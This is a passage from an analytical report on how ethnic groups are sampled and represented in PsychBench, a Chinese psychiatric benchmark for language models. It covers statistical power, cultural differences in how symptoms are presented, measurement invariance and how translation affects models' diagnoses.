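| Rural or urban home | Likely distance from care and, more loosely, schooling and income | Ethnic group, even where the two overlap |

A patient who grew up speaking Bai may be using a second language when interviewed in Mandarin. Language can also keep people out of the data. Kam, Badhwar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Creating diverse and inclusive scientific practices for research datasets and dissemination* that most self-report questionnaires in cognitive test batteries are in English, which limits whom researchers can recruit. A Mandarin rating scale could likewise exclude patients at a Chinese hospital if they cannot complete it and developers leave out incomplete records.

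In the region around Dali, the effects of ethnicity and of where patients live are hard to separate. In the township of Shaxi, which had about 23,000 inhabitants in 2004, 85.1% were Bai, 11.2% Han, 2.4% Yi and 1.3% Lisu. The Bai and Han typically lived on the valley floor, and the Yi and Lisu in scattered mountain settlements. If a model did worse on Yi patients than on Han patients there, the cause could be something about being Yi, or that people from remote settlements reach hospital later and sicker. A developer who recorded only ethnicity could not investigate the second explanation.

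Migration raises a similar problem in Beijing, where 38.5% of residents in 2020 had come from other provinces. A Manchu patient whose family has lived in the capital for generations and one who arrived last year from a village in Liaoning are both counted as Manchu, but they may differ greatly in schooling, speech and access to care. Asking patients about their migration history is more reliable than using their household registration, the official record of where they belong, because people can live in a city for years while still registered in the countryside.

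The published description of PsychBench covers patients' age, gender, marital status, occupation and, for two hospitals, ethnic group. Wang and colleagues do not report the language of the interview, migration or whether patients live in rural areas. The lack of data on rural residence is a large omission for Dali, where 1.9 million of the prefecture's 3.3 million people lived in rural areas in 2020, according to City Population's *Dàlĭ Báizú Zìzhìzhōu*. Although health beliefs are among their reasons for including minority patients, Wang and colleagues do not record them in a form that a tester could use, which leaves the ethnic label to stand in for all these traits.

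Collecting more details about patients also makes them easier to identify, so Kam and colleagues recommend publishing demographic details only in aggregate. The risk is greatest for the smallest groups. PsychBench includes two Hui patients at the Dali hospital, and anyone who knew their ages, diagnoses and approximate admission dates might be able to identify them. Developers can publish totals for the larger groups, keep the full details at the hospital, and let the hospital compute scores for each group. If developers also keep these details out of the model's prompt, testers can analyse them without changing the test.

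### Proportionate sampling and oversampling

The simplest way to decide how many minority patients to include is to match their share of China's population, which was 8.89% in 2020 according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the Seventh National Population Census (No. 2)* (2021). A random sample of 300 people would include about 27 minority patients on average, but could easily include as few as 17 or as many as 36 by chance. On average, about four would be Zhuang, the largest minority. The Bai number 2.1 million, or 0.15% of the population, so developers who matched population shares would need about 20,000 cases to expect 30 Bai patients.

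Proportionate sampling gives a good estimate of the national average, but it says very little about any minority. Oversampling takes more patients from small groups, and the developers then weight the groups back to their true shares:

overall score = 0.911 × Han average + 0.089 × minority average.

How much this gains and costs depends on how widely the marks vary. With a standard deviation of 40 points, as for GPT-4's diagnosis marks, the 95% margin of error for the average of n patients is 1.96 × 40/√n. The difference between two groups, with n₁ and n₂ patients, has a standard error of

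40 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

A true gap must be at least 2.8 times this standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection, known as power.

| Minority and Han patients, out of 300 | Margin for the minority score | Margin for the weighted overall score | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
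|---|---|---|---|
| 27 and 273 (proportionate) | ±15 points | ±4.5 points | 23 points |
| 75 and 225 | ±9 points | ±4.8 points | 15 points |
| 150 and 150 | ±6 points | ±5.9 points | 13 points |

Raising the number of minority patients from 27 to 75 makes the overall score barely less precise and cuts the margin of error for the minority score from 15 points to 9. Going on to 150 reduces overall precision more and narrows the minority margin by less. If the developers need both scores, 75 seems a good compromise. All these margins are best cases because they leave out the design effect.

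The weights of 0.911 and 0.089 are right only if the target population is everyone in China. A benchmark of inpatients needs the minority share of inpatients, which may be lower where minorities have poor access to hospitals, or higher where they have more illness. Surveys differ on whether minorities have worse mental health than the Han. In Guangxi, *Prevalence and factors associated with anxiety and depression among the older people* found more depression and anxiety among older Jing, Zhuang, Mulao and Yao people than among the Han. In Xinjiang, *A Mental Health Survey of Different Ethnic and Occupational Groups in Xinjiang* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) covered 11,891 working adults and found that poor mental health was more common among the Han than among the Kazaks. The two studies differ in ages and methods, so they can't be used to rank ethnic groups, but they make it unwise to assume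 that one national adjustment fits all minorities. Hospital admission figures by ethnic group would be a better source of weights.

The Guangxi and Xinjiang results are also a reason not to analyze all minorities as one group. If a model scored ten points lower for one minority than for the Han and ten points higher for another minority of the same size, the combined minority score would equal the Han score.

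Developers can oversample a minority by recruiting in places where it is the majority. *Knowledge, attitude and willingness of different ethnicities*, a survey in Yunnan about donating one's body to medicine, drew its participants from a town that was 88% Bai, a township that was 73% Yi, another that was 84% Hani, a town that was 86% Dai, and a district that was 88% Han. This is an efficient way to find people, but each group comes from a different place, so a difference between the Bai and the Dai could equally be a difference between two towns. It also leaves out Bai people who live among the Han in large cities and may have quite different lives.

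The alternative is to sample minority patients at a higher rate within every hospital. For example, a hospital could include every eligible Hui patient and one in ten of its Han patients. Both groups then share the same hospital's doctors and style of record, so a comparison between them is much easier to interpret. The hospital must know patients' ethnic groups before anyone selects the cases, and the developers must publish the sampling rates so that others can calculate the weights.

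### The ethnic make-up of PsychBench

The figures below are from PsychBench's table of patient characteristics, which uses "Man" for Manchu and "Zang" for Tibetan and identifies hospitals by number rather than name. The margins in the last column again assume a standard deviation of 40 points.

| Ethnic group | Centre 1, presumably Beijing | Centre 2, presumably Wuhu | Centre 3, Dali | Known total | 95% margin for the group's score |
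|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han | 77 | Not given | 38 | 115 | ±7 points |
| Manchu | 12 | Not given | 0 | 12 | ±23 points |
| Hui | 11 | Not given | 2 | 13 | ±22 points |
| Tibetan | 0 | Not given | 3 | 3 | Too few to estimate |
| Bai | 0 | Not given | 32 | 32 | ±14 points |
| Yi | 0 | Not given | 15 | 15 | ±20 points |
| Other | 0 | Not given | 10 | 10 | Several groups, so no meaningful score |
| All minorities | 23 | Not given | 62 | 85 | ±9 points |

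Of the 200 patients whose ethnic group appears in the table, 85 (42.5%) belong to minorities. The second hospital probably adds very few, since Wuhu's province is 99.3% Han. Even if it adds none, minority patients make up 28% of the benchmark, about three times their share of China's population. PsychBench therefore oversamples minorities, which makes it a far better source of minority cases than a proportionate sample of 300. But Wang and colleagues average all 300 cases without weighting, so the published scores describe neither China's population nor any single group.

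PsychBench's share of minority patients is oddly high for a Beijing hospital. The city's statistics bureau counted 1,047,929 minority residents, or 4.8% of the population (北京市统计局, 2021, *北京市第七次全国人口普查公报（第一号）*). If the hospital's patients mirrored the city, about five in 100 would be from minorities, but PsychBench has 23. Manchus make up 2.1% of Beijing's residents and 12% of the sample, and Hui 1.3% and 11%.

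Some of the Manchu patients could have come from Liaoning, where nearly 12% of people are Manchu, because a leading hospital attracts patients from elsewhere. This does not explain the Hui patients, because Hui people make up at most about 1.3% of the population in Beijing and each province around it. The sample includes no one from Beijing's other minorities, such as its 123,000 Mongols. Most likely, someone selected Manchu and Hui patients deliberately. There is nothing wrong with that, but Wang and colleagues say only that they "collected" patients of several minorities. Without the selection rates, nobody can weight the Beijing cases to match the hospital's actual patient population.

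Dali's figures look more natural. Yunnan has 1.6 million Bai residents, and even if all of them lived in Dali prefecture, they would make up 48% of its population, so 32 Bai patients in 100 is quite plausible. Minorities make up 62% of the Dali sample and 33% of Yunnan's population, but a hospital in a Bai autonomous prefecture should have a higher share than the province, so this gap is not a sign of bias. The sample should be compared with the hospital's own admissions, which Wang and colleagues do not report by ethnic group.

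Every Bai and Yi patient comes from the Dali hospital, and every Manchu patient comes from the Beijing hospital. Comparing Bai with Manchu patients would therefore also compare the two hospitals. No statistical adjustment can separate the two differences, because neither group appears at both hospitals. Of the named groups, only the Han and the Hui do, and Dali has just two Hui patients.

Combining all the minority patients into one group does not solve the problem either. 67% of the 115 Han patients come from Beijing, while 73% of the 85 minority patients come from Dali. If a model scored lower on the combined minority group, the difference between the hospitals would be the first explanation to suspect.

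### What the power calculation covers

The minimum of 86 patients that Wang and colleagues set for PsychBench comes from a power calculation for comparing two groups of equal size. For a difference of half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.5), the approximate formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.5² ≈ 84,

where 1.28 is the value for 90% power. A small correction, for having to estimate the standard deviation from the data, raises the result to 85.03, exactly the number in the paper.

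The benchmark has 100 patients per hospital, which is enough to detect a gap of that size between two hospitals. It has too few patients from any single minority to detect such a gap, since the largest minority, the Bai, has 32.

The calculation also cannot support Wang and colleagues' statement that it strengthens the "generalizability of the results". The formula does not include the target population or how the patients were chosen, so it would give the same 85.03 for patients from a single ward in Beijing.

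### How small a gap the data can reveal

For the 32 Bai patients, the margin of error is 1.96 × 40/√32, or about 14 points. A model that scored 50 on them could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 36 to 64. That 28-point range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 16 models on the diagnosis task, which is about 25 points. A sample of 32 is therefore too small to show whether a model's accuracy on Bai patients is closer to that of the best model or the worst.

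The fairest ethnic comparison in PsychBench is between the 38 Han and 62 minority patients at the Dali hospital. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the difference is 40 × √(1/38 + 1/62), or 8.2 points, so the smallest gap the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about 23 points. If the minority group includes only Bai patients, the smallest detectable gap rises to 27 points. Even a 23-point gap would be very large. It would arise, for example, if a model gave the exact diagnosis for nearly one in four Han patients, completely missed the diagnosis for their minority counterparts, and did equally well on the rest of both groups.

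A gap of 10 points would matter to patients, but a comparison of two groups of this size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting it. If the comparison did detect it, the result would overstate the gap, because an observed gap has to exceed 16 points to be statistically significant. If developers found no significant difference, they could not conclude that the model treats the two groups alike, because the test would have been too small.

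| True gap between two groups | Patients needed in each group, for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 63 |
| 10 points | About 250 |
| 5 points | About 1,000 |

Halving the gap that a benchmark has to detect quadruples the number of patients it needs. Before approaching any hospitals, developers of a new benchmark should decide how large a gap would be unacceptable and work out how many patients they need to detect it. A benchmark that has to detect gaps of 10 points between the Han and each of three minorities needs about 1,000 patients, 250 from each of the four groups.

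Larger studies have the same problem when they divide their samples further. *Religious Involvement and Mental Disorders in Mainland China* analysed 1,150 Hui and 1,620 Han participants separately. Among the Han, people with a religious affiliation had 1.5 times the odds of a mental disorder, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.0. Among the Hui, the ratio was 1.0, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.9. The two ratios do not differ significantly, and the Hui interval includes 1.5, so these results do not show that religion is related to mental disorder in one group and not in the other. The study also had too few cases of alcohol use disorder to analyse it by ethnic group. A psychiatric benchmark that reports scores for each diagnosis within each ethnic group would face the same shortage with far fewer patients.

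### Finding the patients

If about a third of eligible patients at the Dali hospital are Bai, the hospital would have to go through roughly 780 cases to find 250 Bai patients. PsychBench includes only patients admitted after 2022, so including earlier admissions would make this easier, but some records would be older. However, 250 Bai patients from one hospital would give a precise result for that hospital only. It would be better to take 25 Bai and 25 Han patients from each of ten hospitals, calculate the gap between the two groups at each hospital, and average the ten gaps.

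This is more practical for some groups than for others. The Hong Kong Education Bureau describes China's minorities as small in number but widely distributed. The Hui are especially widespread, with more than half a million residents in each of Ningxia, Gansu, Xinjiang, Henan, Qinghai, Yunnan, Hebei and Shandong. Developers could therefore find Hui and Han patients at the same hospitals in many parts of the country, and separate the effect of ethnic group from that of the hospital. By contrast, more than three quarters of the Bai live in Yunnan, so a study of Bai patients will largely be limited to one province. The smallest minorities may not have 250 psychiatric inpatients, in which case it is more honest to describe the individual cases and report no group score.

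Oversampling also burdens minority patients more, because each of them is more likely to have their record used. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 199 people in the United States. Only 64.3% felt comfortable with their medical information being used to build AI tools, 91% wanted to be notified, and 83.4% thought patients should be compensated. The respondents came from an academic medical centre and a research database, so people who distrust medicine are probably underrepresented. Only four described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native, too few to draw conclusions about Indigenous opinion. American attitudes may not apply in China, but developers elsewhere could ask the same questions before they start.

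Wang and colleagues write in their methods section that the ethics committees of all participating institutions approved the study. But in their ethics statement, they write that the de-identified records fall outside the scope of such oversight, and they mention consent only from the psychiatrists who took part. Researchers who seek out minority patients should explain more clearly who agreed to what, especially if they intend to publish the cases.

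### Simulated patients as substitutes

Because real patients from small groups are hard to find, developers may be tempted to have an LLM invent them. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested how well this works for depression in the United States. He gave four inexpensive LLMs descriptions of people with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and had them answer standard questionnaires as each person would be likely to. One questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which scores eight symptoms of depression on a total scale from 0 to 24. Each model answered 30 times for every combination under each of two prompt styles, which produced 28,800 responses. Keough compared the scores with those from a large national health survey.

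The individual answers looked convincing. Among simulated people with raised scores, 97.3% had low mood or loss of interest, at least one of which the DSM-5 requires for a diagnosis of depression. But the simulated population as a whole was far too ill. In every group that Keough could check, the average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points above the survey's, a large error when the real averages are between about 2 and 4. The low-income group had the largest gap, partly because its descriptions mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The gap fell to 4.2 points when Keough compared this group with real Medicaid patients on low incomes. Using a more recent survey also reduced the errors, but did not eliminate any of them.

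The models did not reproduce the differences between groups either. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than white adults on average, but across the four models together, simulated Black adults scored 0.14 points lower than simulated white adults. Both differences are small, but a benchmark meant to compare ethnic groups needs to get such differences right. Keough could not find a simple correction, because the errors for race, income and the other traits did not add up in a regular way. A third of the simulated patients also moved to a different severity category when the same model answered the same prompt again.

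Keough tested cheap models on questionnaires. Stronger models writing full psychiatric records might do better, but showing this would require comparison with real patients. Keough could not check the scores for transgender or multiracial people because he had no suitable survey data for them. A developer who simulates Bai inpatients for lack of real ones has the same problem, since checking whether the simulated patients resemble real ones requires a good sample of real Bai inpatients. Simulated patients can still help developers find faults in prompts and scoring software before they use real records, but they should not count towards the 250.

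## Checking how culture changes the symptoms in the record

With enough patients from each ethnic group, developers can see whether a model scores lower for one group. To explain a gap, they also need to know how the patients' symptoms were recorded. Culture can change how a symptom is recorded, or whether it is recorded at all, when the patient decides whether it is worth mentioning, when an interpreter translates it and when the clinician writes it down.

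A man who sees exhaustion as his illness and sadness as its natural result may mention only the exhaustion. A model reading his record then can't distinguish him from a man who was never sad. Emphasising bodily symptoms in this way is called somatic presentation. Patients may also use an idiom of distress, a way of expressing suffering that members of a community share. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of one such idiom in Namibia, notes that the DSM-5 now includes idioms among its "cultural concepts of distress". Unlike diagnoses, these idioms make sense only in their social setting.

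Idioms are hard to translate, even when a dictionary offers an equivalent. *Trauma and mental health of medics in eastern Myanmar's conflict zones* reports that the Karen term for depression literally means "the heart falls down". The Burmese term for stress means "mind suppression", and speakers associate it with palpitations, lost sleep and being unable to eat. "Stress" is a correct translation, but a psychiatrist reading the English would miss the bodily symptoms. *Dusukasi*, on new and expectant mothers in rural Mali, explains that the word *hamin* can refer to one symptom of a wider condition or to a local syndrome of anxiety, depending partly on how long the trouble has lasted, so a glossary can't settle which one a patient means.

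### How Chinese patients present depression

The best-known evidence comes from the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman. Around 1980, Chinese psychiatrists diagnosed fewer than 1% of outpatients with depression and 31% with neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", according to *The Chinese Experience of Rapid Modernization*. Neurasthenia overlaps with depression but emphasises fatigue, poor sleep and pain. According to *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”* (Dere, Sun and colleagues, 2013), Kleinman studied 100 patients with neurasthenia and found that 87 met the American criteria for some form of depression. Their main complaints were headaches (90%), insomnia (78%) and dizziness (73%), and only 9% reported depressed mood.

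These figures show how much a record can depend on the interviewer. The patients' own accounts gave little hint of depression, and Kleinman identified it by careful questioning. We cannot infer from the figures how depressed Chinese patients in general present, because Kleinman selected people with a diagnosis that already emphasised the body.

Parker and colleagues (2001) directly compared Malaysian Chinese outpatients with Australian outpatients of European descent. Asked for their main complaint, 60% of the Malaysian Chinese patients named a bodily symptom, compared with 13% of the Australians. But when the same patients filled in a symptom questionnaire, both groups reported bodily and psychological symptoms.

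Ryder and colleagues (2008) tested how the method of assessment affects the symptoms patients report. They compared 175 Han Chinese outpatients in Changsha with 107 Canadian outpatients of European descent in Toronto, using an open conversation, a structured interview and a questionnaire. The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms in the conversation and the structured interview, but not on the questionnaire. The difference in the conversation shrank markedly once the researchers allowed for demographic differences. An earlier study by Simon and colleagues, of 1,146 patients in 14 countries, is consistent with these findings. The balance of bodily and psychological symptoms was similar across the countries, but patients without a regular doctor were more likely to present with bodily symptoms.

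The way clinicians ask about symptoms can therefore affect the record as much as which patients they ask. If one hospital in a benchmark uses structured interviews and another uses open conversation, their records may differ even if their patients do not. Developers should note the type of interview for each case, especially when most ethnic groups appear at only one hospital, as in PsychBench.

Dere and colleagues went back to the Changsha and Toronto data to look at individual symptoms. The table gives some of their results.

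| Symptom | How it came up | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Patient volunteered it | 56.0% | 48.6% |
| Fatigue | Patient volunteered it | 21.1% | 28.0% |
| Pain | Patient volunteered it | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Hopelessness | Patient volunteered it | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Weight gain | Structured interview | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| Sleeping too much | Structured interview | 5.7% | 17.8% |

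The Chinese patients volunteered depressed mood at least as often as the Canadians. The clearest differences were in hopelessness and in two bodily symptoms. Those bodily symptoms were more common in Toronto, the reverse of what the usual account of Chinese patients predicts.

Kleinman had worked at the same institution about 25 years earlier. The rise in depressed mood from 9% to 56% is an imperfect measure of change because he studied only patients with neurasthenia. By 2002, though, clinicians there rarely used that diagnosis, and patients apparently described their distress in a new way. *The Chinese Experience of Rapid Modernization* connects such shifts with more individualistic values and freer expression of emotion. A benchmark that uses decades of records may therefore mix patients who learned different ways of talking about the same illness.

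The comparison between the two cities has weaknesses. The Toronto clinic specialised in depression and took referrals from family doctors, while most patients in Changsha referred themselves to a clinic for a wider range of disorders. About 64% of the Toronto sample met the criteria for a major depressive episode, compared with 50% in Changsha, so differences in illness, as well as culture, may explain why the Chinese patients reported fewer psychological symptoms overall. Both samples also came from leading psychiatric clinics in large cities, and people who see a village doctor about headaches may present quite differently.

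*The structure of the symptoms of major depression* examined depressed Han Chinese women and found symptom clusters also seen in Western samples. It concludes that depression in China and in Western countries is more alike than different.

Even large group differences are a poor guide to individuals. In the study by Parker and colleagues, 40% of the Malaysian Chinese patients did not give a bodily symptom as their main complaint, so a clinician or model that predicted one because the patients were Chinese would have been wrong about that 40%. Developers should use group differences to decide what to check in the records, but should not include those differences in the prompt.

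### Bai, Yi and other minority patients

Nearly all of this research on China concerns the Han. Studies of minorities mostly report how many people score above a threshold on a questionnaire, which provides little evidence of how minority patients would describe their symptoms to a doctor.

Guo and colleagues found moderate to severe depressive symptoms in 25.5% of minority participants and 19.0% of Han participants. After they adjusted for age, income, trauma, illness and other factors, minority participants' odds of these symptoms were 1.18 times those of Han participants (95% interval 1.07 to 1.29). The survey recorded ethnicity only as Han or other, so it has no separate figures for the Bai or the Yi. The questionnaire existed only in Mandarin, and local interviewers asked the questions in regional dialects for people who couldn't read or understand it, so participants may not all have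 answered quite the same questions.

When researchers separate the minorities, the results differ between groups. *Academic Performance and the Link with Depressive Symptoms* reports average depression scores of 5.88 for rural Han students, 5.96 for Tibetans and 6.46 for Yi. Only the Yi differed significantly from the Han, by just over half a point. *Prevalence and factors associated with anxiety and depression among the older people* reports that among older people in Guangxi, the Jing had the highest rate of mild depression and the Zhuang had the highest rates of moderate and severe depression.

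*Dissecting clinical and biological heterogeneity in clinical states of bipolar disorder* found no ethnic difference in clinical state among 3,085 people treated in China over ten years, including 141 Tibetans. Of the Tibetans, 40% were in a manic state and 56% in a depressive one, compared with 39% and 57% of the Han. These categories are broad, and two patients in the same state may describe it in very different words.

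Wang and colleagues write that ethnic groups differ in how their illnesses present. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it for Bai or Yi patients. As a first test, someone who can read the PsychBench records could compare how often they mention low mood, pain or poor sleep for the 32 Bai patients and for the 38 Han patients at the same hospital.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in each group

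Comparing questionnaire scores between groups makes sense only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that equally ill people tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. For example, if students in one group get up at five to do farm work, they may report more tiredness and worse sleep without being more depressed, so their higher scores would partly reflect the early mornings.

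Surveys of depression show how large the problem can be. *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress* cites a 1993 survey in seven regions of China, which found that only 16 of 19,223 people (0.08%) had ever had depression. A survey in Shenzhen in 2006 and 2007 put the figure at 6.5%. Depression is unlikely to have become nearly 80 times as common in 14 years, so much of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed and how.

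Between 1982 and 1986, lay interviewers in Taiwan used a Chinese translation of an American diagnostic interview and found that 1.5% of people had ever had major depression, compared with 2.9% to 19.0% elsewhere. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* reports the suspicion that stigma made people reluctant to admit mental symptoms. A later study in Taiwan supports this, since it found that people who reported depression were much more impaired than Americans who did, as one would expect if people in Taiwan admitted symptoms only once the symptoms were severe.

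To test invariance, statisticians model each answer as

answer = ν + λθ + ε,

where θ is how ill the person is, λ is how strongly the question responds to illness, ν is the answer expected at a baseline level of illness, and ε is the remaining variation. They then require more and more of this model to be equal across groups:

- the same questions belong together (configural invariance);
- λ is also the same (metric invariance);
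- ν is also the same (strong invariance);
- the variance of ε is also the same (strict invariance).

Comparing group averages requires at least strong invariance. For questions with a few fixed answers, thresholds between neighbouring answers take the place of ν.

Some questionnaires pass tests of whether they work the same way across ethnic groups. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* covers 23,182 people in the Netherlands of Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Ghanaian and two Surinamese backgrounds. The PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8, met all four conditions. This is good evidence against assuming that every ethnic difference in scores is an artefact. It doesn't establish that the Mandarin version works equally well for Yi speakers, and it doesn't apply to free-text hospital records, which have no fixed questions.

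A related method, differential item functioning analysis, checks whether people from two groups who have the same overall level of symptoms differ in their chances of reporting a particular symptom. Dere and colleagues adjusted each psychological symptom for the patient's total psychological score and compared the groups' adjusted averages. They found differences in three symptoms. Chinese patients reported more depressed mood and more loss of emotional response than their total scores predicted, and Canadian patients reported more hopelessness.

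But the total includes the suspect symptoms, so it can make other symptoms look unusual. The researchers removed loss of emotional response, the item with the largest difference, and repeated the calculation. The difference in hopelessness was no longer significant, but depressed mood still stood out. Anyone who applies the method to a benchmark should repeat the calculation in the same way before attributing a difference to a particular symptom.

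### How unequal recording produces unequal scores

An invented example shows how this can affect a model's score. Every patient in groups A and B has depression. Clinicians record low mood for 80% of patients in group A but only 50% in group B. In both groups, the model detects depression in 85% of cases whose record mentions low mood and in 55% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
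| Records that mention low mood | 80% | 50% |
| Depression recognised if the record mentions low mood | 85% | 85% |
| Depression recognised if it does not | 55% | 55% |
| Overall score | 79% | 70% |

The score for group A is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 55 = 79, and for group B it is 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 55 = 70. The model therefore misses 21% of the depressed patients in group A and 30% of those in group B. A test that changes only the ethnic group stated in the record would not detect this difference, because the model gives the same output for otherwise identical records.

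In general, when the model treats both groups' records alike,

gap in scores = (difference in recording) × (difference in recognition).

Here this is 0.30 × 30 points, or 9 points. The gap disappears if either factor is zero.

The right remedy depends on why low mood is missing from the records. To find out, developers could re-interview a random sample of patients from each group, asking everyone about mood in the same careful way. If 80% of patients in both groups have low mood, clinicians are failing to ask about it effectively or record it in group B. Better interviewing would raise that group's score to 79%, provided the model's recognition rates stayed the same. If only 50% of group B have low mood, the records are accurate and the model relies too heavily on one symptom. Raising its recognition rate for records without low mood from 55% to 75% would cut the gap between the groups from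 9 points to 3.

Overall scores can also be equal when the model treats the groups differently. Suppose the model recognised depression in 94% of group B's records that mention low mood and 64% of those that do not. Group B would then score 79%, the same as group A, but only because the model was more likely to diagnose depression in group B. Developers should therefore report recognition rates separately for records with and without the symptom.

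Developers also need cases without depression, because a model that diagnosed depression in everybody would score 100% for both groups in this example. Real records that both mention low mood can still differ in severity and other symptoms, so developers need to match them on those too.

### What translation does to a model's answers

Translation can change a model's answers even when the facts stay the same. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 200 emergency psychiatric notes from one South Korean hospital, 50 each for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. A small model that can run on an ordinary computer translated each note into English. It then chose the two most likely of the four diagnoses, once from the Korean text and once from its own translation.

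The model's first choice was right for 59% of the notes in Korean and 74.5% in English. When either of its two choices counted, the difference nearly disappeared (90% and 89.5%). Many of the errors in Korean came from overdiagnosing bipolar disorder. Of the 200 patients, 50 had it, but the model put it first for 119 in Korean and 45 in English. As a result, it correctly identified more of the bipolar patients in Korean (47 of 50) than in English (34 of 50), despite its lower overall score.

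Kim and colleagues also asked the model for five clues from each note. It invented 30.2% of its clues when the notes were in Korean and 13.4% when they were in English. A few of the invented clues came from mistranslations, such as "grandmother" for "mother". The reviewers found about two translation errors per 250 words but judged that none would change a diagnosis. Notes with more errors did not lead to significantly worse diagnoses.

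The study can't tell whether the models read English better or the translation changed the text, so it doesn't establish that developers should translate every record into English. Kim and colleagues point out that the translation may have turned Korean expressions into more explicit, conventional English, which would make the cases easier. Their example of what can get lost is *hwabyung*, a Korean term for suppressed anger at an injustice, which people often feel as tightness in the chest or rising heat. Translating it as "depression" would give away part of the answer, and translating it as "chest tightness" would leave out the anger. The hospital also encouraged its doctors to write in standard psychiatric terms, so many of the patients' own expressions were probably lost before translation.

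Language can change the errors a model makes even when its overall accuracy changes little. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and Chinese and had them rate the severity of depression on four levels. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower in Chinese for GPT-4o and 3 points lower for Qwen3, but the errors shifted towards milder ratings. GPT-4o underestimated severity in 43 posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. In a clinic, this could delay help for Chinese speakers with severe depression.

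A translation program produced the Chinese posts from English originals, so the experiment tests the effect of the language a model reads, not of how Chinese people express distress. Another translation method gave broadly similar results. Both models are now old, and developers would have to repeat the test on current ones.

To separate the effects of language and culture, an experiment has to vary each separately. Jia, Lam and Wang (*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, 2026) did this with one message from a friend who seemed mildly depressed. They presented the message in Chinese or English and told the model to respond like someone living in China or the United States, which gave four combinations.

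### Testing models on cultural differences in symptoms

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether LLMs know how depression symptoms differ between cultures. They gave five models a list of 14 symptoms, five of them bodily, and asked them to choose those of a depressed person from one of six countries. If the models followed the older clinical research, they would choose more bodily symptoms for Japanese, Chinese and Indian people than for Americans, Canadians and Australians. With English prompts, they did so in only 3 of 30 settings. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the expected pattern in half the settings. The models kept choosing fatigue and depressed mood, whatever the prompt language or the person's country.

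It isn't clear that a model should pass this test. A model that predicted bodily symptoms for every Chinese patient would have misjudged many patients in Changsha, where more than half volunteered depressed mood. Sakai and colleagues note that the East–West contrast may depend on the situation, and that there is much variety within countries. For a benchmark, it matters more whether the model correctly interprets what an individual patient means, including when the patient uses an idiom.

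A test of this kind needs a standard from the community concerned. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compares LLMs' judgments of distress in social media posts with those of particular communities instead of one general standard. A psychiatric version could present real expressions from Bai or Yi patients, in the original language and in translation, and ask Bai- or Yi-speaking clinicians what each could mean. The model should get credit for recognising that an expression is ambiguous. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (2026) points out that human clinicians misread such expressions too, but can ask the patient to explain. Benchmarks with live consultations, such as LingxiDiagBench, could test whether a model asks.

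### Checks to run on the records

Where the interview and the record are in different languages, developers should keep the patient's original words beside the translation. A bilingual reviewer can then mark each symptom that the translator misread, left out or added, the three kinds of error that Kim and colleagues counted. Interpreters should write down idioms as spoken and explain them in a note. Developers can also have the text translated back into the original language by someone who does not look at the source. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, used this check for 30 real cases in English and Polish. Back-translation catches changes of meaning but can miss idioms, because "depression" translates back correctly even if the patient said something else.

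Clinicians who know the patients' culture should read a random sample of records from each group before they see any model's answers. They can mark passages where a phrase may have a local meaning or where an expected question seems to be missing. Two reviewers should work separately, because people from the same ethnic group can disagree, and an urban psychiatrist may not know how villagers talk about illness. Developers should publish how often the reviewers disagreed.

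Reviewers can't learn from a record what nobody asked the patient, so for new cases clinicians can use the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview. Its 16 open questions cover how patients understand their problem, what they think caused it and where they have looked for help. *A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome “El Salto”*, a case report on a woman who felt her anxiety as a bodily sensation, recommends the interview for finding out whether a symptom is specific to a culture. The report also suggests asking how patients would describe their feelings to a close friend or relative. If interviewing everyone takes too long, developers can interview a random sample from each group and compare the answers with the hospital records. It is too late to interview the patients in PsychBench, who have left hospital.

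Finally, developers can test the records for differential item functioning by treating each mention of a symptom as an item. For depressed patients, they would fit

log odds that the record mentions low mood = a + b × severity + c × group,

where group is 0 for one ethnic group and 1 for the other. If c is zero, clinicians record low mood equally often for equally ill patients. Rates of 80% and 50% at the same severity mean odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so c would be −1.39 for the group with fewer mentions. The severity score should come from a source other than the record, such as a questionnaire that the patient completed, because a score taken from the record would have the same gaps. That questionnaire in turn needs measurement invariance.

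Detecting a difference as large as 80% against 50% with 80% power takes about 40 depressed patients in each group, and detecting 80% against 70% takes about 290. PsychBench has only 32 Bai patients across all diagnoses, so a test on them could miss even the larger difference.

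## Setting reference diagnoses that are valid across ethnic groups

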